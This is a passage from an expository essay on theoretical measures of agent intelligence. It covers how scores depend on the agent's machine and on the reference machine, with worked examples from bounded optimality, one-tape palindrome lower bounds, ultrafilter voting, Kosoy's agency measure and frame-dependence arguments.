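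Their framework also restricts which goals an agent can have. The bridge transform can show that the world is running a program but never that it isn't, because a closer look might reveal small details that depend on the program. The agent must therefore never prefer that the world run fewer programs. In the discussion under *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy gave the example of an agent that cares only about its experiences of a red room and a green room. For this agent, having neither experience must be the worst outcome and having both must be the best. Death is therefore the worst thing that can happen to a selfish agent, and an additional copy of it can never make matters worse, even if that copy suffers. People can easily imagine lives worse than death, and in a review a year later Kosoy called this conflict the strongest objection to the theory.

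*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which credits Kosoy with the mathematics, removes the restriction. Its new bridge transform assumes, roughly, that the world isn't running a program unless the agent's beliefs imply that it is. As a result, an agent that knows nothing is confident that physics and computation are unconnected, but if it then learns a program's output, it concludes that the world is running that program. This is odd because more knowledge should narrow down the possibilities, and here it introduces one that the agent had excluded.

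The revision treats the agent's body as another part of the universe, but a footnote adds that formal guarantees and learning still require assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also calls the lack of a theory of learning the biggest remaining gap in the framework. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) extends the framework to quantum physics and describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative".

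Kosoy has since sketched a definition of learning for such agents that resembles the child and adult machines of 2014 in its design. A learner runs experiments on a simulator, which is a universal computer, and then writes a program for a controller, which deals with the outside world. The learner has to trust both the simulator's reports and the controller. Kosoy assumes that any computation that eventually finishes will finish quickly if training lasts long enough. The side effects of running the simulator don't count. The definition refers explicitly to the source codes of the simulator and the controller, so anyone who applies it must first describe those two machines.

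## Whether agents of different designs can still be compared

Once a tester has fixed an environment and a machine *M*, the better of two programs for *M* is the one with the higher score. If one program is written for *M* and the other for a different machine, *M*′, both still have scores, but the difference between them combines the effect of the program with the effect of the machine.

In the deadline example, rule r2 scored 0.25 on *M* and rule r3 scored 0.455 on a machine twice as fast, a gap of 0.205. How much of this gap is due to the change of rule depends on whether we change the rule or the machine first. If we first move r2 to the faster machine, its score rises by 0.125, and switching to r3 then adds 0.08. If we switch rules first, the score on *M* falls by 0.04, and the faster machine then adds 0.245. If the two programs use different machine languages, neither can run on the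 other's machine, so we can't do either calculation.

In some measures, the scores of two agents don't have the same meaning. Squark's February 2014 score is an average over possible worlds whose weights depend on the innate model N, so two programs with different innate models are scored using different weights. Budgets counted in steps cause a similar problem, because one step on *M* may do as much computation as ten on *M*′.

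Theorists have found several ways to compare such programs anyway, but each gives something up.

### Scoring the program and its machine together

The simplest method is to treat each program and its computer as one agent and run both agents in the same environment for the same number of seconds. Their scores are then on one scale, and r3 on the faster machine beats r2 on *M*. Orseau and Ring's measure allows this comparison in principle, because one distribution ρ can describe a world that runs either agent.

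Comparing agents together with their machines gives a buyer what they need to choose between two finished robots. It is less useful to a designer deciding which program to install on a third computer, since the winner may have done better because of its processor.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, also scores whole physical systems, but by the number of independent outputs they can produce. The score is the logarithm of that number divided by the system's total description length. A table that stores 2^20 answers (about a million) in 20 million bits scores 20/20,000,000, or one millionth. A circuit that takes 10,000 bits to describe and can produce 2^64 independent outputs scores 64/10,000, or 0.0064. If the descriptions cover hardware as well as software, this scale can be used to compare designs of any kind. However, description length depends on the language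 of the description, so the scale needs a reference machine. The score also doesn't account for how long each answer takes.

A tester who scores whole systems still has to decide where each system ends. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) repeats Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Its other example is a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. The agent could include the whole network or only the last few layers, and this choice can change important quantities, including the best policy. Similarly, a coding agent given a larger container is a different agent if we count the container as part of it, and otherwise the same agent in a different environment.

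The function we say even a single logic gate computes depends on a convention. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) describes a gate whose output is 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes AND. If 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes OR. As with Putnam's rock, the labels affect which program we say the device is running, but a tester can still score the device's effects on the world.

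### Ignoring constant factors

Computer scientists routinely compare algorithms without naming a computer. They ask how running time grows with input size and ignore constant factors. Course notes from the University of Illinois give two reasons for ignoring these factors: changing the computer can alter them, and the linear speed-up theorem suggests that constant-factor improvements are easy to obtain.

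Russell and Subramanian adapted the idea to agents. Let V*(*l*, *M*, *n*) be the lowest value that program *l* gets on machine *M* in any environment of complexity *n*, and let *kM* be a version of *M* that is *k* times as fast. Program *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal on *M* if there are constants *k* and *n*₀ such that, for every rival program *l*′ and every *n* above *n*₀,

V*(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ V*(*l*′, *M*, *n*).

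On a machine *k* times faster, the program does at least as well as any rival does on the original machine. The same *k* must work against all rivals. Russell and Subramanian speed up the machine instead of giving the program more time because their programs control how long they compute. They would be happy with such a program unless *k* were enormous.

They also construct a universal program that meets this standard under any time pressure. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. With the three rules from the deadline example, it does nothing, then runs r1 twice, then r3. On *M*, r3 would finish after 11 seconds, which is too late because the deadline always falls within 10. On a machine four times as fast, r1 first finishes after 0.5 seconds and r3 after 2.75.

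The best sequence on *M* is r1 followed by r2, which produces an answer of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and one of quality 0.5 after 7. At every moment, the universal program on the faster machine has an answer at least as good. Its average reward is about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best sequence on *M*.

The factor of four arises because the universal program allows each attempt twice as long as the one before. Suppose the best program for some deadline answers after *t* seconds. The universal program's first attempt of at least *t* seconds lasts less than 2*t* seconds, so all its attempts up to and including that one take less than 4*t* seconds in total. A machine four times as fast therefore completes them within *t* seconds. In Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorting simulation, the universal program on such a machine had higher throughput and accuracy than the best program on the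 original machine at every arrival rate they tried.

The universal program scores higher because only it gets the faster machine. On that machine, r3 alone would score about 0.58, slightly more than the universal program's 0.55. A designer can therefore use asymptotic bounded optimality to show that a program is within a constant factor of the best, but not to compare two such programs on the same hardware or to rank programs that fail the standard. Russell and Subramanian hoped that later work would supply a notation for programs that fail it, like the one computer scientists use for running times.

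### A change of machine that no constant covers

The constant-factor approach works when *M*′ is a faster version of *M*, but it can fail when *M*′ has a different structure. One example is recognising palindromes, which are words that read the same in both directions. A Turing machine with two tapes can do this by copying the word to its second tape, moving one head back to the start, and comparing the letters as the heads move in opposite directions. This takes about 3*n* steps for a word of *n* letters.

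A machine with one tape has to carry each letter across the word to its partner, which takes about *n*²/2 steps. For a word of 1,000 letters, that is 500,000 steps instead of 3,000, or about 170 times as many. For a million letters, it is about 170,000 times as many.

A better program could carry several letters on each trip, but York University's *Time lower bound for palindromes* (2008) proves that every one-tape machine needs a number of steps proportional to *n*² in the worst case to check whether a string of *n* letters is a palindrome. This is because the head can carry only as much information as the machine's internal state can hold.

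UC San Diego's *CSE200 Lecture 1* calculates how many steps the machine needs to check a word of length *n*. The first quarter of the word is any string of 0s and 1s, the middle half is all zeros, and the last quarter should be the first quarter in reverse. To check the word, the machine has to carry about *n*/4 bits across the zeros. If it has 16 internal states, each crossing carries at most 4 bits, so the head has to cross a typical point in the middle about *n*/16 times. There are *n*/2 such points, so the total is about *n*²/32 steps. Adding internal states reduces the total only by a constant factor.

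Now suppose an agent earns 1 if it correctly says within 10*n* steps whether an *n*-letter word is a palindrome, and 0 otherwise. A two-tape machine can always earn 1. No fixed speedup lets a 16-state, one-tape machine do so for words of every length. If it runs *k* times as fast, it can take 10*kn* steps in the same time, which is too few for some words once *n* exceeds about 320*k*. With *k* = 1,000, for example, it fails on some words longer than about 320,000 letters.

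Maass proved in *Quadratic lower bounds for deterministic and nondeterministic one-tape Turing machines* that a one-tape machine can need quadratic time to simulate a two-tape machine, even if both have an extra input tape that they read in one direction.

One-tape and two-tape machines would count as equivalent if we ignored squared slowdowns as well as constant factors, as computer scientists do when they ask only whether a problem takes polynomial time. But 3 million steps and 500 billion would also count as equivalent, so this standard is useless for an agent with a deadline. The constant-factor standard is more useful for ordinary processors, because a phone's processor can imitate each of a desktop's instructions with a limited number of its own if it has enough memory.

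### Keeping only the rankings that hold on every machine

A tester can compare programs on a family of machines instead of choosing one, and rank program A above program B only if A scores higher on every machine. Russell and Subramanian use similar reasoning about deadlines. If one sequence of rules has an answer at least as good as another's at every moment, its value is at least as high for every distribution of deadlines, so we can compare the two without knowing when the deadline is likely to fall.

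With the three rules, the surviving rankings depend on the range of speeds:

| Speeds in the family, relative to *M* | Rankings that hold at every speed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | none |
| 0.8 to 2 | r2 above r1 |
| 1 to 2 | r2 and r3 above r1 |
| 1.5 to 4 | r3 above r2, and r2 above r1 |

The result is generally a partial order, so some pairs have no ranking. In the family of machines with speeds from 1 to 2, r2 is better on the slower machines and r3 on the faster ones, so neither ranks above the other. A designer can still learn from this that the choice between r2 and r3 depends on the processor and that r1 is a poor choice on any machine in the family.

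Testers who disagree about which family of machines to use can still agree on some rankings. If agent A ranks above agent B in a large family, it also ranks above B in any smaller family drawn from it.

If the family of machines is too large, the method may be unable to rank any two programs. Hibbard showed that a suitable choice of reference machine lets any one environment almost determine the score. If we allow every reference machine, A can therefore rank above B only if it does at least as well in every environment, and Leike and Hutter's result about dominance implies that no such pairs exist. The tester has to exclude some machines, and the ranking depends on which ones. The method also requires both programs to run on every machine in the family, so it can't rank two programs that each run on only one kind of hardware.

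Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, applies similar reasoning to tasks. System A is more adaptable than system B if it completes every task that B completes and some others. A system that can sort letters, add numbers and play chess is therefore more adaptable than one that can only sort letters and add. Neither can be ranked against a system that can only translate. Bennett compares whole systems, so their hardware can be completely different.

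### Letting environments vote

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) proposes a way to compare agents without weighting environments, so it needs no reference machine to supply the weights. It treats each environment as a voter that votes for whichever of two agents earns more total reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same.

The problem is how to combine the votes. A reasonable rule should respect unanimous preferences, and should choose between two options based only on how voters rank those two. By Arrow's impossibility theorem, any such rule gives one voter all the power if there are finitely many voters. With infinitely many voters, other rules with these properties are possible, and each corresponds to a mathematical object called an ultrafilter.

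An ultrafilter is a list of winning coalitions. In Alexander's comparison, agent A is more intelligent than agent B if the environments where A earns more form a winning coalition. The list has to follow four rules:

- The empty coalition doesn't win.
- If a coalition wins, any larger coalition that contains it wins too.
- If two coalitions win, the voters who belong to both also form a winning coalition.
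- For every coalition, either it or everyone outside it wins.

The third rule prevents circular rankings. If A beats B in one winning coalition of environments and B beats C in another, A beats C in every environment that belongs to both. Those environments also form a winning coalition, so A ranks above C.

The simplest ultrafilter counts a coalition as winning if it contains one particular environment, which makes that environment a dictator. Alexander shows that this is a bad measure because, for any agent and any single environment, there is another agent that ignores everything it observes, replays the first agent's actions and earns the same reward.

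A free ultrafilter has no dictator. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but that nobody can construct a concrete example. Suppose A wins in all the even-numbered environments and B wins in all the odd-numbered ones. Some free ultrafilters rank A first and others rank B first, and the four rules give no reason to prefer one kind over the other. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of ultrafilter instead of the choice of weights.

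Alexander's comparison uses a free ultrafilter, so no finite group of environments can decide the result. If agent A earns more in the first trillion environments and agent B earns more in all the others, B is ranked as more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, gives most of the weight to a few simple environments. A tester using Alexander's comparison also has to choose the infinite sequence of environments, and still has to specify the agent's machine, because the comparison applies to policies, not programs.

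The comparison is mainly useful for proving general theorems, for example about how a team's intelligence depends on that of its members. Alexander leaves open whether these theorems also hold for more practical measures.

### Scoring behaviour by how hard it is to match

Vanessa Kosoy later proposed a measure that scores a policy by how complex another policy must be to do as well. The idea is that a policy shows goal-directed intelligence if a short description of a goal explains behaviour that no short program could match. Kosoy's research agenda, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), includes a version called the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. For a fixed prior over environments, the score of a policy π is

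g(π) = the maximum, over all goals U, of [K(π′) − K(U)],

where π′ is the simplest policy that achieves U at least as well as π does, and K is Kolmogorov complexity.

Suppose a policy plays chess so well that any program that matches its results takes at least 5,000 bits, while the goal of winning at chess takes 800 bits to describe. The policy then scores at least 4,200. We can't give a random-looking policy a high score by inventing the goal "do exactly what this policy does", because describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing the policy. The policy "always guess 1" scores close to zero at best, because its program is very short.

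Changing the reference machine still changes the score, but much less than in Legg and Hutter's measure. If the interpreters are at most 100 bits long and the prior stays fixed, K(π′) and K(U) can each shift by at most 100 bits. Each policy's score then shifts by at most 200, and the gap between two policies by at most 400. A policy that scores 5,000 stays ahead of one that scores 4,000, but may not stay ahead of one that scores 4,800. In Legg and Hutter's measure, the same 100 bits can multiply an environment's weight by 2^100. In Kosoy's original version, the prior isn't fixed, and complex priors lower the score. Kosoy argued that changing the reference machine also shifts that score by at most a constant.

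Some very capable agents have short programs, which may limit their scores. A brute-force planner needs only a general search routine, a description of its goal and a number that sets how long to search. Even a very large number can have a short description. If the routine takes 2,000 bits and the number takes 20, the planner's score may be limited to a few thousand bits however well it performs. A reader made this objection with a heuristic calculation, and Kosoy agreed that the version without limits on computation was only a toy model.

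Kosoy's remedy counts computation as well as program length. The complexity of a policy becomes a weighted sum of its description length, the logarithms of the times needed to prepare it and to run it, and the memory needed for each. If the logarithm of time has a weight of 1, a search through 2^1,000 possibilities adds about 1,000 bits, so a brute-force planner no longer counts as simple.

The complexity term makes the measure depend on the agent's machine again. Someone has to set the weights on time and memory and choose which machine's steps to count. Because the measure uses the logarithm of time, making the machine ten times as fast changes the time penalty by only about 3 bits when time has a weight of 1. A quadratic slowdown, like the one for palindromes, doubles the penalty, from about 20 bits for a million steps to about 40 for a million million.

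Kosoy argued that increasing the resources computing requires lowers a policy's score by at most a constant. If so, an agent that is very intelligent when computing requires few resources remains very intelligent when it requires many. This guarantee is stronger than the one Legg and Hutter's measure provides, but it concerns agents with very high scores and doesn't determine which of two agents with similar scores is more intelligent. In the 2023 agenda, Kosoy still lists the search for a suitable prior as an open problem, and suggests that putting arbitrary limits on ordinary programs doesn't work well and that a better language for describing environments may be necessary.

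### Stating which resource counts

Other recent proposals make the choice of resource an explicit part of the measure. McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, derives rewards from the environment itself, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure needs someone to supply them. The tester must first choose a resource to count, such as program length, running time or energy, and each choice gives a different reward.

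The choice of resource matters because a plan can use little of one resource and a lot of another. Suppose an agent has to open a safe with a six-digit code. A program that contains the code needs only one attempt, but storing the code takes about 20 bits. A program that tries every code in order needs only a short loop, but it can take a million attempts. The first plan is better if we count attempts, but the second may be better if we count program length.

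According to McCane, the choice of resource also determines whether an algorithm can compute intervention complexity. It can do so in polynomial time if the resource is the number of actions, but if the resource is program length, it needs an oracle, an imaginary device that supplies information the agent lacks. McCane proposes giving an agent two scores, one for how close it comes to the best result possible with the oracle and one for how quickly it improves with experience. Two designs could share one score and differ in the other, so this method can also leave pairs unranked.

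*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) fixes a budget of computational work that covers everything the agent does, including reading observations, choosing what to compute and updating its beliefs. It defines a task's complexity as the number of extra bits of input the agent needs to reach a required standard within that budget. For example, one route planner might need 200 bits of hints with a budget of a million operations and none with a billion, while another might need 50 bits with either budget. Which planner needs less help therefore depends on the budget.

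A tester can use these measures to compare agents of different designs only if the resource can be counted the same way for all of them. Joules and seconds can be counted the same way for a brain, a phone and a data centre, but counts of operations and bits of program depend on the instruction set.

### Whether dependence on a standard defeats comparison

Every ranking these methods produce depends on at least one choice. Whether this is a serious defect depends on how one understands relative measurement.

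Abel and colleagues argue that agency, a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, can be measured only relative to a reference frame. Choosing a frame means deciding where to draw the system's boundary, which causal variables to use in judging whether the system is the source of its own actions, which goals to count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour to count as adaptation.

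The choice of goals shows why they think a frame is necessary. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C perfectly achieves the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock rolling downhill achieves the goal of rolling downhill. A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, since no behaviour earns more than any other. To exclude such cases, an observer has to add a principle, such as preferring simple goals or counting only goals that help predict the system.

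This is a good argument that "Is this thermostat an agent?" has no answer without a frame, but it doesn't show that comparison is impossible within one. Speed is also relative. Measured from the road, a car travelling at 100 km/h is faster than one travelling at 80. Measured from the first car, the first car is standing still and the second is moving at 20 km/h, so the ranking is reversed. Drivers still compare speeds without difficulty because they all measure from the road.

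Comparison would fail only if two agents ranked differently under different frames and there were no reason to prefer one frame. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary and say it is unclear which principles for making it are defensible, but they don't show that all frames are equally good for a given purpose. They haven't yet defined frames mathematically, and they leave open what their argument implies for intelligence, because the relationship between agency and intelligence is unsettled. Legg and Hutter already make some of these choices, since their measure specifies what counts as an action, an observation and a reward.

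Bennett considers it "pointless" to make claims about performance from the software alone, because hardware can change what software does. In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) proposes treating the universe as the only interpreter, which every system then shares. On this view, agents of different designs can still be compared, but only as whole systems, software and hardware together.

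If r3 scores higher than r2 on every machine in a stated family, a designer can use that comparison of the two programs without knowing which of those machines the agent will run on. The word "pointless" therefore goes too far, but Bennett is right that the comparison must specify the family, because the programs alone don't support it.

Bennett's alternative also needs a stated standard. It describes each system within an "abstraction layer", a finite vocabulary of facts that might cover everything that can be true of one computer. The best policy is the "weakest" one that fits the examples, meaning the one that rules out the fewest possibilities beyond them. If two policies fit every example, one that allows 12 further outputs is weaker than one that allows 5. In experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing weak policies generalised 110% to 500% better than choosing simple ones.

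The proof that weakness is the best guide assumes a fixed vocabulary in which every task is equally likely. Bennett justifies this by arguing that nothing in the environment favors one goal over another, but what counts as equally likely depends on the vocabulary. With equal probabilities, red gets one half if the vocabulary distinguishes only "red" from "not red", but one third if it distinguishes red, green and blue. Bennett also compares vocabularies with each other and finds that the best one includes every possible fact, but no system that people can build could use it, so someone still has to choose a vocabulary for real systems.

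Many researchers consider dependence on the machine harmless as long as they state it. Russell and Subramanian openly call bounded optimality a "machine-dependent standard of rationality". *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) goes further and argues that computers are Turing machines, so their physical form doesn't influence their computations. However, it assumes computing power and energy are so abundant that thinking takes negligible time and energy, which excludes cases where a slower processor makes an agent miss its deadline.

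Once a tester states the standard, the score is well defined and other people can check it. The tester also has to explain why the standard suits the purpose of the comparison, because a clearly stated standard can still produce a score that isn't worth having. For example, a tester could openly use Hibbard's specially built reference machine to put almost any agent first. The choice of the agent's machine is easier to justify than the choice of reference machine. A company that will run its agent on a particular phone has an obvious reason to test it on that phone, but no equally obvious reason to prefer one universal computer to another when deciding which environments are simple.
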